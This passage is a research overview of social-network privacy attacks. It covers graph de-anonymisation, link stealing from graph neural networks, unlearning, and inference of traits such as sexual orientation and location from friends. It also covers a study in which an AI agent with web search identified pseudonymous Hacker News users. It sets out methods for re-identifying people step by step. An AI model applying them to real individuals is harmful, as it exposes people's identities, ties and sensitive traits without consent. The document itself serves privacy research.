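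How much each of those accounts would reveal depends on what the service shows its users. Korolova, Motwani and colleagues (2008), in *Link Privacy in Social Networks*, measure this by "lookahead". With a lookahead of 0, users see only their own friends. With a lookahead of 1, they also see their friends' lists, and with a lookahead of 2, they also see the lists of their friends' friends.

Suppose everyone has 190 friends, the Facebook average in 2011, and no two accounts reveal the same tie. An attacker would then need about 362 million accounts to see all 68.7 billion friendships with a lookahead of 0, 1.9 million with 1 and 10,000 with 2. The real numbers would differ, because friends' circles overlap and an attacker would target well-connected accounts. Korolova and colleagues conclude that the attack is feasible in practice and advise services to limit lookahead to 1 or 2 where possible,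 though by this rough estimate an attacker would need about 190 times as many accounts at 1 as at 2.

Facebook later dropped the public profiles that Bonneau and colleagues had used, according to Ruan and colleagues.

### Planting a pattern before the graph comes out

A company that shares its graph with researchers may replace every name with a random number. Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, showed how an attacker could prepare for this in advance:

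1. Before the release, the attacker creates a few accounts and ties them together in a chain, then flips a coin for every other pair to decide whether to tie them too.
2. The attacker ties each target to a different combination of the planted accounts.
3. Once the graph is out, a program looks for the planted accounts. It starts at every node with the right number of ties to be the first account in the chain, looks among that node's neighbours for one that fits the second, and so on.
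4. The planted accounts show which nodes are the targets, and the attacker can see which targets are tied to each other.

The researchers simulated this on LiveJournal, a blogging site with 4.4 million people and 77 million friendships in its main network. The friendships were already public, so the experiment exposed nobody. Seven planted accounts were usually enough. With them, an attacker could identify 70 targets on average and check which of the 2,415 possible pairs were friends. Seven accounts can mark this many people because each target is linked to a different combination of accounts, and there are 127 combinations.

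A small pattern can be unique in a huge graph because, as the pattern grows, the probability that any given choice of other people matches it shrinks faster than the number of choices rises. With *k* planted accounts among *n* people, there are fewer than *n*^*k* ways to choose *k* other people in order. Each choice matches the pattern with probability at most 2^(−(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)/2), because the attacker decided (*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)/2 of the possible ties by coin flip. Backstrom and colleagues proved that accidental copies become very unlikely in a large network once *k* is somewhat above 2 log₂ *n*, which is about 44 for LiveJournal. Seven accounts were enough in practice because the program also checked how many ties each planted account had. Without that check, the attack would have failed, since every possible seven-account pattern of this kind already existed somewhere on LiveJournal.

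They also proved that, to work on any network, an attack like this needs a number of accounts that grows at least in proportion to √(log *n*). A second version of the attack comes close to that limit. In a network of 100 million people, 12 planted accounts could identify three chosen people with at least 99% probability. But this version takes much more computing and is easier for the company to notice.

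Ordinary users can do something similar without planting anything. On LiveJournal, a user and two or three well-connected friends could often find themselves in the anonymised graph by comparing their connections. They could then identify anyone connected to a unique combination of group members, though this usually exposed only a few people.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, doubted that planted accounts would work on a large scale. Many services record a tie only if both people confirm it, so the targets would have to accept requests from strangers. On services that record one-sided ties, a cluster of accounts that no real user has linked back to would stand out. In another copy of the LiveJournal graph, they found no naturally occurring group of seven accounts that both had the required chain and lacked incoming ties. They thought planted accounts would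 be more useful for identifying a few people as a starting point.

### Spreading from a few known people

Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack needs a second graph with names, such as one from another service that many of the same people use. The attacker first identifies a few people, called seeds, who are in both graphs, then follows their connections outwards to match more people.

Suppose a company publishes the seven-person graph without names, and an attacker has already recognised Ben and Dev. On another service, where names are visible, Omar is friends with both. Only one node in the nameless graph is connected to both Ben and Dev, so it must be Omar. The other service also shows that Ana is friends with Ben and Omar. Apart from Dev, only one node is connected to both of them, so that node must be Ana. The attacker has now identified four people and can use them to find the rest.

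On large graphs, the program scores each possible match by how many of the two nodes' neighbours it has already matched to each other. It adjusts the score so that people don't rank higher just because they have many ties. It accepts the best match only if its score is well above the second best and the comparison gives the same result in the other direction. It also rechecks earlier matches as it matches more nodes, because it makes most of its mistakes early.

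For their main test, Narayanan and Shmatikov used 224,000 Twitter users as the anonymised graph and 3.3 million Flickr users as the named one. They checked the results on about 27,000 people whose names or usernames matched on both services, and used 150 of these as seeds. The program identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and left 57% unmatched. These percentages give more weight to people with more ties.

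When the program named someone, it was wrong 28% of the time. Later work, such as *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016), quotes the 12.1% as the error rate, but that is a share of everyone in the test, including people the program didn't name. In 41% of the mistakes, the program picked someone directly tied to the right person.

The result is still impressive, because fewer than 15% of these people's relationships were the same on both services. But the people in the test may have been unusually easy to match. Those who get the same distinctive username on two sites may be early adopters of new services, and the program may do worse on everyone else.

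How much of the graph the program can match depends heavily on the number of seeds. In experiments on pairs of graphs with more than 100,000 people each, it either stalled after a few dozen correct matches or went on to match much of the graph. The change came somewhere between 15 and 45 seeds. This range depends on the graphs, but an attacker can keep collecting seeds until the matching spreads.

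Bhagat, Cormode and colleagues (2010) warn that when a company publishes updated versions of its anonymised graph, an attacker may be able to identify people by combining the versions. For example, if the attacker knows that Dev joined between two releases, Dev must be one of the new nodes in the second.

### Winning a prediction contest by looking up the answers

In November 2010, the competition site Kaggle opened a contest in link prediction. It published a graph of 1.1 million people with their names removed and asked teams to predict which of 8,960 further pairs were connected. Half of those pairs were. Participants then learned on the contest forum that the graph came from Flickr, where anyone could look up who was connected to whom.

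Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how they won. They collected their own copy of part of the Flickr graph, with names, and matched it to the anonymised one. They looked for seed matches among the people with the most incoming ties, because the same people tend to be popular in both copies. They compared how much the followers of each pair overlapped and picked ten matches by eye. Starting from these, their program matched about 120,000 people in a few hours on an ordinary laptop, and 99.3% of the matches they could check were correct.

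After a second round that focused on the contest pairs, they had identified both people in 64.7% of the pairs, with 95.2% accuracy. They could then check their own copy to see whether each pair was tied. An attacker has to identify both people to learn about a tie, so the share of ties exposed is roughly the square of the share of people identified. Here, the program had identified 79.7% of the people, and 0.797² is about 64%.

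The winning team used ordinary link prediction for the pairs they couldn't look up with confidence. Their final AUC was 0.981, compared with 0.969 for the runners-up, who used only link prediction. So re-identification was only slightly better than a very good predictor at guessing ties in this contest, but it also identified the people, which link prediction can't do.

The matching worked far better than it had between Twitter and Flickr because both copies of the graph came from the same service, about six months apart. More than 98% of the contest ties that could be compared still existed. The organisers accepted the entry. Flickr's graph was already public, so the matching revealed nothing private.

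People with few ties were harder to identify, and their ties were also harder to predict. The AUC for link prediction fell to 0.881 on the pairs that the team couldn't look up.

Narayanan and colleagues chose their seeds by hand, but attackers can automate both finding seeds and re-identifying people. After the contest, the team wrote a program that could automatically find seeds among the most popular people. In *Learning to de-anonymize social networks*, Sharad (2016) trained models to re-identify people and complained that the belief in anonymisation "refuses to die".

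### When must matching succeed or fail?

Mathematicians study a simplified version of the problem in which *n* people form ties at random, and each of two services records a random share of those ties. Nobody can identify a person from ties alone if the two graphs have none of that person's ties in common. If both services record an average of *d* ties per person, this is true of about *n* × e^(−*d*) people. In a population of a million, that is about 6,700 people if *d* is 5 and 45 if *d* is 10. The number falls below one when *d* is more than ln *n*, which is about 13.8 for a million people.

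Below that threshold, no method can be expected to identify everyone, however much computing power it has. Above it, in a large graph where most pairs have no tie, the correct matching is almost certainly the one that makes the most ties agree, because swapping two people's names would misalign the ties they have in both graphs and create few new agreements. But there are far too many possible matchings to check them all, so seeds are very useful in practice.

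Real friendships don't form at random, so the threshold is only a rough guide. Some people have hundreds of ties and others a handful, so an attacker could identify the well-connected people long before the rest. Most attacks don't need to identify everyone.

Some people, like Carla and Nora in the seven-person graph, are impossible to tell apart even in a perfect copy, but that doesn't protect their friendships. An attacker who knows that the two remaining nodes are Carla and Nora doesn't need to know which is which, because both are friends with Ana, Ben and each other.

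Group memberships can identify people, as friendships can. *Fundamental Privacy Limits in Bipartite Networks under Active Attacks* (2021) considers an attacker who has the groups' membership lists and can find out, one group at a time, whether an unknown person is a member. Picking out one person from 49,164 takes at least 16 yes-or-no answers, because 15 can distinguish only 32,768 people. It usually takes more, since most people don't belong to most groups. In simulations with that many LiveJournal users and 1,517 groups, the attacker almost always succeeded when about 1% of the information was missing, but 1,517 groups weren't enough when closer to 10% was missing.

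### Identifying people from what they write

As Narayanan and Shmatikov point out, a site where people use invented names but leave their ties public has in effect already published an anonymised graph. An attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for a company to release one. Language models can now also work out who the site's users are from their posts.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI could identify people from their online posts. They used 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of its answers were right. For most of the others, it gave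 no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to be anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some details. It appears to have identified nine of them, though nobody could confirm it for certain. Models have improved since these tests, so current ones would probably do better on the same material.

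Searching the web separately for each person is slow, so the researchers also built a system that compares large sets of profiles. A language model extracts clues from each person's posts, the system looks for similar profiles, and a model then examines the best candidates and rates its confidence. When matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, the system found 45.1% of the matches when tuned so that 99% of its answers were right. An older method without language models found 0.1%.

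Some ties were already in the text, because Lermen and colleagues left in the names of people the users had mentioned, reasoning that these were too broad to identify a user on their own. Nobody seems to have measured how much a graph of ties would add to the posts, but the arithmetic suggests that it could add a lot. Suppose an account's posts fit ten people equally well, and the account is tied to another that the attacker knows is Ben's. One of the ten, Dev, is a friend of Ben's, and each of the other nine has a 5% chance of being one. The tie changes the odds that the account is Dev's from 1:9 to 1:0.45, which raises the probability from 10% to 69%. A second tie that is equally rare and independent of the first would raise it to 98%.

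An attacker could also use text to find the seeds for matching two graphs. At the success rate on Hacker News, finding 150 seeds would take about 225 attempts and cost $225 to $900, provided those people also appeared in the attacker's named graph. About one seed in ten would be wrong, but Narayanan and colleagues say their method works even if some seeds are wrong. The matching could then extend to people who had never posted anything, because it relies only on their ties.

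## Can a trained model reveal the friendships in its training data?

An attacker who can't get a copy of a company's graph may still be able to query a model trained on it. Suppose the example service trains a graph neural network to predict each member's interests. An advertiser who asks about a member gets back probabilities for sport, music and food. The network uses friendships to compute these probabilities, although its answers don't list any friendships.

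### Why friends get similar outputs

A real graph neural network learns how to combine friends' numbers, but a plain average is enough to show the effect. Suppose the network averages each member's numbers once with those of their confirmed friends:

| Member | Sport, music, food (own profile) | After averaging with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 |
| Ben | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.325, 0.250, 0.425 |
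| Carla | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 |
| Dev | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.150, 0.350, 0.500 |

One way to measure the distance between two people's outputs is to add up the squared differences and take the square root. For Ana and Dev, the distance is √(0.25² + 0.05² + 0.20²) = 0.32. For Ana and Carla it is zero, because both outputs are averages of the same three people.

| Pair | Friends? | Distance between profiles | Distance between outputs |
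|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Carla | yes | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Ana–Ben | yes | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Ben–Carla | yes | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Ben–Dev | yes | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Carla–Dev | no | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Ana–Dev | no | 0.99 | 0.32 |

From profiles alone, an attacker would guess that Carla and Dev are friends, since both like food. After averaging, the four pairs of real friends are all closer together than the other two pairs. Real outputs rarely separate friends from non-friends this cleanly, because further rounds of averaging also make friends of friends more alike.

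### Link stealing

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced link stealing attacks, which treat similar outputs as a sign of a tie. In one scenario, a social network hires another company to build a fake-account detector and sends it some of the detector's outputs for debugging. The company can compare these outputs even though it never receives the graph.

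The attacker may also have profile data for the people in the graph, a list of some of the ties, or a different graph to practise on. The attacker may have any combination of these three, including none, which gives eight versions of the attack. An attacker who has only the model's outputs ranks pairs of people by the distance between their outputs. One who knows some of the ties can train a classifier on them. One who has only a practice graph trains a model on it, learns how the outputs of tied pairs differ from those of other pairs, and uses that difference to infer ties in the target graph.

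The researchers tested the attacks on three graphs of scientific papers that cite each other and five graphs of molecules, so none of the ties were friendships. An attacker who had only the model's outputs reached an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer, one of the citation graphs, but only 0.635 on one of the molecule graphs. An attacker who also knew half of the ties reached AUCs between 0.882 and 0.973. Adding profile data raised the AUC above 0.95 on seven of the eight graphs.

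These tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. When Xinlei He and colleagues sorted the Citeseer pairs into two groups by distance, they found 99% of the ties, and 79% of the pairs they flagged were real ties. But the full graph has only one tie for every 1,170 pairs of papers. With the same error rates, about 0.3% of the pairs flagged in the full graph would be real ties.

In *LinkThief*, Zhang (2024) points out another weakness. Attacks that look for similar outputs miss ties between people whose outputs differ. A friendship that someone wants to hide may well be one of these, for example if the friend belongs to a different circle.

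### Changing one person's data

*LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) measured influence instead of similarity. In its scenario, one division of a company holds data about users and another holds the graph. The first division sends in user data and gets predictions back. An attacker there could slightly change one person's data, ask for the predictions again and see whose predictions changed.

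In the averaging example, a change to Ana's numbers would move Ben's and Carla's outputs but not Dev's, so the attacker could tell who her friends are. With two rounds of averaging, Dev's output would also move, because part of the change would reach him through Ben. Carla's output would move by 31% of the change, Ben's by 23% and Dev's by 13%, so the two friends would still stand out. Fan Wu and colleagues proved that in a standard network with *k* rounds, a change can't affect anyone more than *k* steps away.

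The attack was tested on mutual friendships from Twitch, a streaming site. A model was trained on users in Spain to predict whether a streamer uses explicit language, then applied to users in other countries. The attacker targeted 500 random users at a time and had to guess how many friendships they had with each other.

| Country | Attacker's estimate of the number of ties | Ties found | Precision |
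|---|---|---|---|
| France | about right | 78% | 84% |
| France | twice the real number | 95% | 51% |
| Russia | about right | 79% | 72% |
| Russia | twice the real number | 95% | 44% |

These results are much stronger than a high AUC would be, because the attack had to pick the ties out of all 124,750 pairs among the 500 users.

Comparing outputs for similarity found almost none of the same ties. The model chose between only two categories, so many strangers would have had nearly identical outputs. The test may also have been unfair to this method. Fan Wu's team used correlation distance, which had worked best for link stealing. If the model returned two numbers per person, that measure could take only its lowest or highest value, making it almost useless for ranking pairs.

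The model can't have memorised the French and Russian friendships, because it was trained only on users in Spain. It revealed them because it used the French and Russian graphs to compute its predictions. If the company deleted a friendship from the graph, the same model could no longer reveal it this way.

### Rebuilding the whole graph

Fu and Chen (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, tested how much of a graph's structure an attacker could recover. Their attacker knows who is in the graph, has their profile data and knows the number of ties. The attacker scores every pair of people, then links the highest-scoring pairs until the graph has that number of ties.

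They measured success by the overlap between the real ties and the guessed ones, using Jaccard's coefficient. If each set has 100 ties and 40 are in both, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. The table gives the average overlap for samples of 100 nodes from two citation graphs, the music site LastFM, and Emory University's Facebook network.

| Graph | Random guessing | Similar outputs | Influence | Best attack after the defence |
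|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 2% | 28% | 100% | 3% |
| Citeseer (citations) | 2% | 17% | 100% | 4% |
| LastFM (social) | 4% | 25% | 100% | 6% |
| Emory (social) | 10% | 18% | 100% | 13% |

The influence attack recovered every tie, and did so again when the researchers targeted the complete Cora, Citeseer and Emory graphs. The model used the same graph for training and prediction, and the attacker could send unlimited queries. As in the Twitch test, the attack could therefore recover the ties from the graph the model was using for prediction, whether or not the model had memorised anything.

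The defence, Private Graph Reconstruction, replaces the real ties with fake ones. It starts with all the people and no ties, then adds one tie at a time between people who have no real tie. Each time, it picks the tie that most helps a new model match the original model's predictions. The company then releases the new model, which uses no real ties in training or when making predictions.

The new model lost at most 0.87% of the original's accuracy. The best remaining attack on Emory did little better than random guessing, and an attacker who knew how the defence worked gained no more than 0.4 percentage points. Fu and Chen acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee of its own. They also combined it with methods that provide edge differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one tie can affect the output.

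### Did the model memorise the tie, or was it predictable?

An attack can correctly identify a friendship either because the model memorised it, leaving a trace of it in the weights during training, or because the friendship was predictable anyway. Even if a model had never learned that Ana and Carla were friends, its outputs for them might still be similar because both are friends with Ben.

To test whether a model has memorised a friendship, researchers can train a second model in the same way but without that tie, then run the same attack on both. Both models must make their predictions from a graph that omits the tie, because otherwise the attack may recover it from that graph. If the attack does equally well on both models, training on the tie gave the attacker no advantage. If it does worse on the second model, the difference measures memorisation.

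The attack papers mostly used weaker baselines. Xinlei He and his team compared link stealing with ordinary link prediction and with predictions from profile data alone. On six of the eight graphs, profile data predicted ties better than the model's outputs did. On Citeseer the outputs were better, with an AUC of 0.959 compared with 0.878, but that doesn't prove memorisation. A network can give two papers similar outputs by averaging over the rest of the graph, even if the tie between them wasn't in its training data.

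*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also uses link prediction as a baseline and reports that model outputs can reveal "surprising" ties that link prediction misses. This suggests the outputs contain extra information, but it doesn't show whether that information was memorized in training or comes from the graph the model uses to produce its outputs. Fan Wu's team compared their attack with random guessing and with methods that infer ties from how similar two people's outputs or profiles are. Fu and Chen compared their graph reconstruction only with random guessing.

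Fu and Chen's defence allows a rough version of the retraining test, because the defended model was trained without any real ties. They ran a link stealing attack on equal numbers of tied and untied pairs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack's accuracy fell from 85% before the defence to 66% after it on Cora, from 88% to 61% on Citeseer, and from 63% to 51% on Emory. The attack could therefore predict some of the citations from a model that was not trained on them, though information about the real ties may also have leaked in through the original model's predictions, which the defence tries to match.

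### Can a company remove a tie from a model?

In *Lethe*, D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test that included retrained models. They wanted to know whether a company could make a model forget particular ties without retraining it, a process called unlearning. They removed 5% of the ties from each graph and tried 15 unlearning methods. An attacker then had to distinguish the removed ties from an equal number of random pairs that had never been tied.

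The attacker could query the model and knew all the remaining ties. The model used only those ties to make its predictions, so any trace of the removed ones had to be in its weights. The table shows the AUC of link stealing against the original model and against one retrained without the removed ties. The results are for ties in well-connected parts of each graph.

| Graph | Original model | Retrained without the ties |
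|---|---|---|
| Photo products bought together | 0.639 | 0.635 |
| Computer products bought together | 0.525 | 0.587 |
| Citations (DBLP) | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Flickr | 0.746 | 0.765 |
| Citations (ogbn-arxiv) | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The attack did about as well, or better, on models that had never seen the ties, so the AUC of 0.833 in the last row is not evidence of memorisation. D'Angelo and colleagues treat 0.5 as the ideal result, so by their standard even a retrained model leaks. An AUC of 0.5 is a reasonable goal for someone who wants the tie to stay secret, but removing the tie from the model can't achieve it if the rest of the graph reveals the tie.

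A further test on the photo products supports this explanation. When the attacker could see none of the remaining graph, the AUC on the original model fell from 0.64 to 0.52, close to guessing. Random untied pairs also made the task easier, as in tests of link prediction. The researchers chose them to avoid the opposite problem, where untied pairs with many common neighbours look more connected than the pairs that were really tied.

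These results don't rule out memorisation. Retraining raised the AUC for computer products by 0.06, which suggests that chance differences between training runs could hide a small effect. An average over thousands of ties could also hide a few that the model had memorised.

A model that suggests friends might memorise more, because it learns to predict the ties themselves. D'Angelo and colleagues trained models to predict ties on two of the graphs and attacked them by measuring influence. On DBLP, the attack's AUC for ties in well-connected parts was 0.719 against the original model and 0.674 against the retrained one. In sparse parts, it was 0.757 and 0.741. But on the photo products, the attack did slightly better against the retrained models, so the results are at most a hint of memorisation.

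Some unlearning methods made the removed ties easier to detect. UNSIR, which damages a model with noise and then repairs it, raised the AUC on photo products from 0.639 to 0.867. The retrained model scored 0.635, so UNSIR itself must have caused the increase. A company that used UNSIR to make a model forget Ana's friendship with Carla might make that friendship easier to detect.

Three other methods guarantee a result close to that of retraining, but they took longer than retraining on all five graphs. Retraining a standard network took less than a minute on each graph, but it would take far longer on a service with hundreds of millions of users, where unlearning would be most useful.

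### From citations to friendships

Although D'Angelo and colleagues label the Flickr graph as social, its nodes appear to be images rather than people, so their main results include no friendships. Papers tend to cite others on the same topic, so a model that uses papers' words to sort them by topic will produce similar outputs for many papers that cite each other. Friends may be much less alike in whatever a model predicts. On Twitch, where the model predicted explicit language, similar outputs revealed almost nothing about who was friends with whom. A model that predicted people's home towns would probably reveal more.

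Influence attacks carry over better because they don't require friends to be alike. But people usually have more friends than papers have citations, so each one affects the output less. In a plain average, each of a person's *d* friends contributes 1/(*d* + 1) of that person's output. The average Citeseer paper has about three citation links, so each contributes about a quarter. For a Facebook user with 190 friends, the 2011 average, each contributes about 0.5%. An attacker can still detect such a small effect if the service returns enough decimal places and adds no noise.

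Fu and Chen found that an influence attack was sometimes less accurate on friendships than on citations. They tested it on three types of model, using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Against the simplest type, the attack was always right on both the citation graphs and Emory's Facebook network. Against the other two, it was right 92% to 100% of the time on the citation graphs but only 74% and 78% of the time on Emory's network.

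By the same arithmetic, people with few friends should be more exposed. In the example, half of Dev's output comes from Ben, his only friend on the service, while each of Ben's three friends contributes a quarter of Ben's output. On Twitch, the attack found 93% of the ties among Russian users with at most five friends, compared with 66% among those with at least ten. In France, the figures were 93% and 81%. However, 500 people with so few friends have few ties among themselves, so the two 93% figures are based on a small number of cases.

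D'Angelo and colleagues found a similar pattern for ties in sparse parts of a graph. On four of their five graphs, the influence attack had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.85 on these ties, compared with 0.38 to 0.64 on ties in well-connected parts. They attribute the difference to a trace that unlearning fails to remove. But on DBLP, the AUC for ties in sparse parts was 0.748 for the original model and 0.749 for the one retrained without them, so memorisation can't explain why these ties were easier to detect.

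## What can others learn or do once they know who someone's friends are?

Someone who has worked out a person's friendships, whether from address books, public friend lists or a model's outputs, can use them to guess other facts about that person, such as where they live or who they are dating. They can also exploit a friendship directly, for example by sending the person a message in a friend's name.

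### From friends to traits

The guesses rely on homophily, the tendency of people with similar traits to be friends. Suppose 10% of a town is Catholic, and 30% of a Catholic's friends are Catholic. If everyone has the same number of friends, about 7.8% of a non-Catholic's friends must be Catholic on average, because each friendship between a Catholic and a non-Catholic counts once for each group.

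Each Catholic friend therefore multiplies the odds that a person is Catholic by 0.30 ÷ 0.078, or about 3.9. Each friend who isn't Catholic multiplies them by 0.70 ÷ 0.922, or about 0.76. Nora's odds start at 1 to 9, and the service knows the religion of her three friends:

| Catholics among Ana, Ben and Carla | Chance that Nora is Catholic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 86% |

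The 86% is too high because the calculation treats the three friends as independent evidence. Ana, Ben and Carla are friends with one another, so they would tend to share a religion whatever Nora's was. If they always did, the three would count as one friend, and the chance would be only 30%.

### Groups can reveal more than friends

In *To join or not to join*, Zheleva and Getoor (2009) tested how well such guesses work on real sites. They hid a trait on a random half of the profiles and tried to recover it from the rest. The Flickr data covered 9,179 users from 55 countries. The Facebook data covered 1,598 first-year students at a small college and had no groups, so the researchers used favourite books, music and films instead.

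| What the program used | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer overall | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| The most common answer among friends | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Which particular people were friends | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Groups | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |
| Selected groups, for about half of users | 83.6% | 77.2% | 46.6% |

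Counting friends' traits was almost useless for inferring a person's own. Only 23.5% of Flickr ties joined people from the same country, and 49.9% of Facebook ties joined people of the same gender, which is what chance would produce.

The program in the third row did better because it learned which individuals were informative. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that friends of friends reveal hidden online traits* describes a pattern that could explain this. Some men have mostly male friends and others mostly female ones, so the average shows no preference even though individuals have strong ones. If 80% of Ben's other friends are women, a friend who hides their gender is probably a woman too, regardless of Ben's own gender.

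Groups were even better for inferring country and gender. The best results for Flickr came from groups whose members were mostly from one country. One such group was "::PONX::", which is the title of a Mexican magazine. It helped the researchers infer that a user who claimed to be from all over the world was most likely from Mexico.

No method predicted students' political views clearly better than guessing the most common answer, and the one based on groups did worse. Zheleva and Getoor suggest that students' taste in books and films may have little to do with their politics.

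Users have some control over what their groups reveal. When Flickr users with hidden profiles stayed out of the groups dominated by one country, the group method stopped working. Nora can't do this, because other people uploaded her ties.

### Guessing about people before they joined

Horvát and colleagues had to simulate who joined Facebook when they predicted ties between non-members. Sarigol and colleagues could use the real order in which people joined Friendster, because the site numbered its users as they signed up. Their data covered 3,431,335 public profiles and about 11 million friendships. They tried to predict users' sexual orientation, which they took from the profile field on whom a user wanted to date.

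The researchers first tested whether they could infer the orientation of members who keep it private. They took the 1,027,400 people who had stated an interest in men, women or both, left a random 10% to 90% of these statements visible, and trained a random forest to predict the rest. Its inputs were counts of the ages, genders, relationship statuses and orientations of people up to three steps from each user in the social graph.

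The second test was about non-members. The researchers treated the earliest users as members and everyone who joined later as non-members, then assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of the members had uploaded their contacts. The program's only information about a non-member was which of those uploads included them, and what the members who uploaded them and those members' friends had disclosed.

To compare groups of very different sizes, they used Cohen's kappa, which is zero for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement:

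κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Their privacy leak factor is the slope of a straight line through the kappa scores. It measures how fast kappa rises as more users disclose their orientation in the first test, and as more people join in the second. In the first test, gay men lost far more privacy than straight men when other users disclosed their orientation. The factor was 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men, so if the share of users who disclosed rose from 10% to 90%, kappa would rise by about 0.19 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men.

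In the second test, the average factor was between 0.12 and 0.16, depending on how many members uploaded contacts. The factor was highest for bisexual women, at 0.30 or more. Network growth made no detectable difference for gay women.

The factor measures how much other people's choices change the risk, so a high factor doesn't mean the guesses are accurate. When 60% of people were members and 90% of members uploaded their contacts, the program was right about 52% of the non-members who had at least one friend who was a member. Straight men made up 47% of the people in the first test. If the mix was similar in the second, guessing that everyone was a straight man would have been right nearly as often.

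*Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) examined Friendster again and added marital status. It was another historical audit of what the service could have predicted about people before they signed up. Science News reports that married people tended to befriend other married people, while gay men were more likely to be friends with other gay men and with women. Garcia writes in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* that the predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared information, and that the two effects reinforced each other. That makes sense, because a new user reveals little about their friends unless they share something, and sharing reveals more about a person when more of that person's friends have joined.

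Garcia deliberately kept the method simple so that nobody could use it to build real profiles. More determined predictors would probably do better.

### Finding a city from friends on Twitter

Garcia and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on Twitter, which was still active. They picked 1,017 users at random and treated anyone a user had mentioned at least four times as a friend. They could locate 630 of the users. For each of these, they guessed the most common city among friends who had joined Twitter before the user did and who, judging by their use of its phone app, had shared their contacts.

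Half of the guesses of a Twitter user's location based on their friends were within 68.7 km, and 32% named the right city. With random Twitter users in place of friends, the median error was 6,308.9 km and almost none of the guesses named the right city. Methods that use everything a user posts typically have a median error of 28 to 57 km, so a very simple guess from friends came close to their accuracy.

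But random users from all over the world are an easy baseline to beat. A service that has Nora's phone number can usually tell her country from the first few digits, so a fairer test would measure how much her friends reveal beyond her country.

The ties are a bigger problem because the researchers found them in tweets that people posted after joining. Some of the friends may have met on Twitter, in which case no address book could have revealed the friendship before they joined.

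The program also tried to predict what users wrote in their profile biographies. Overall it did no better than with random users. It did better for people with an above-average number of friends already on Twitter, who were again more exposed.

### How much do friends' posts reveal?

Friends can also reveal facts about someone directly. *From an Authentication Question to a Public Social Event* (2022) cites a study that inferred marriages, graduations and recovery from surgery using only the replies people received on Twitter.

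Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, tried to calculate how well any program could predict a person's writing from their friends' posts. They used about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most.

At every word of a user's posts, they found the shortest run of words that had not already appeared in a friend's earlier posts. Longer runs mean that the friend's writing is a better guide to the user's. They estimated the uncertainty about the user's next word, in bits, as

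*h* = *N*ᵤ log₂ *N*_f ÷ (sum of the run lengths)

where *N*ᵤ and *N*_f are the number of words the user and the friend have written. If the friend has written 30,000 words and the runs average 2.25 words, *h* is 14.9 ÷ 2.25 = 6.6 bits. That is as uncertain as a choice between 2^6.6, or about 97, equally likely words. From *h*, the researchers calculated the highest possible share of words that a program could guess correctly.

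| Earlier posts available | Highest possible share of words guessed |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 53% |
| Many strangers' | 51% |
| Many friends' | 61% |
| Many friends' and the user's own | 64% |

The researchers estimated the limits in the last three rows by extending the trend beyond 15 accounts. Their best-known finding, that friends provide 95% of the achievable accuracy, comes from dividing the third row by the fourth.

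That doesn't mean a program could learn 95% of what there is to know about someone. Strangers' posts already give 51%, because people use the same common phrases and talk about the same news. Friends' posts provide 9.6 of the 12.8 percentage points of improvement over strangers, or 75%. Many of the words a program could guess would also reveal nothing personal.

The figure may also be too high for someone who has never joined. Friends who often mentioned a user were better predictors of that user's posts. Nobody can reply to Nora on a service she doesn't use. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that friends would behave differently if a user left.

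Strangers' data, like friends' data, can reveal information about a person. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study that compared nearly 6,000 Twitter users' friends with strangers who had been in the same places. Friends were usually better predictors, but many such strangers could outperform a few friends.

### Why an average says little about one person

*You are Who You Know and How You Behave* (Gong and Liu, 2016) combined friendships with public reviews and likes for 1.1 million users of Google+ and Google Play. Its program gives votes to people whose friends and tastes are similar to the target's, and they vote for the cities they have lived in. It correctly inferred where 57% of users had lived. For the half of users it was most confident about, it was right more than 90% of the time.

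It must therefore have been right about fewer than 24% of the other half. The 57% average is far from the accuracy for either group, so anyone who wants to rely on a guess about Nora needs to know how confident the program is about her.

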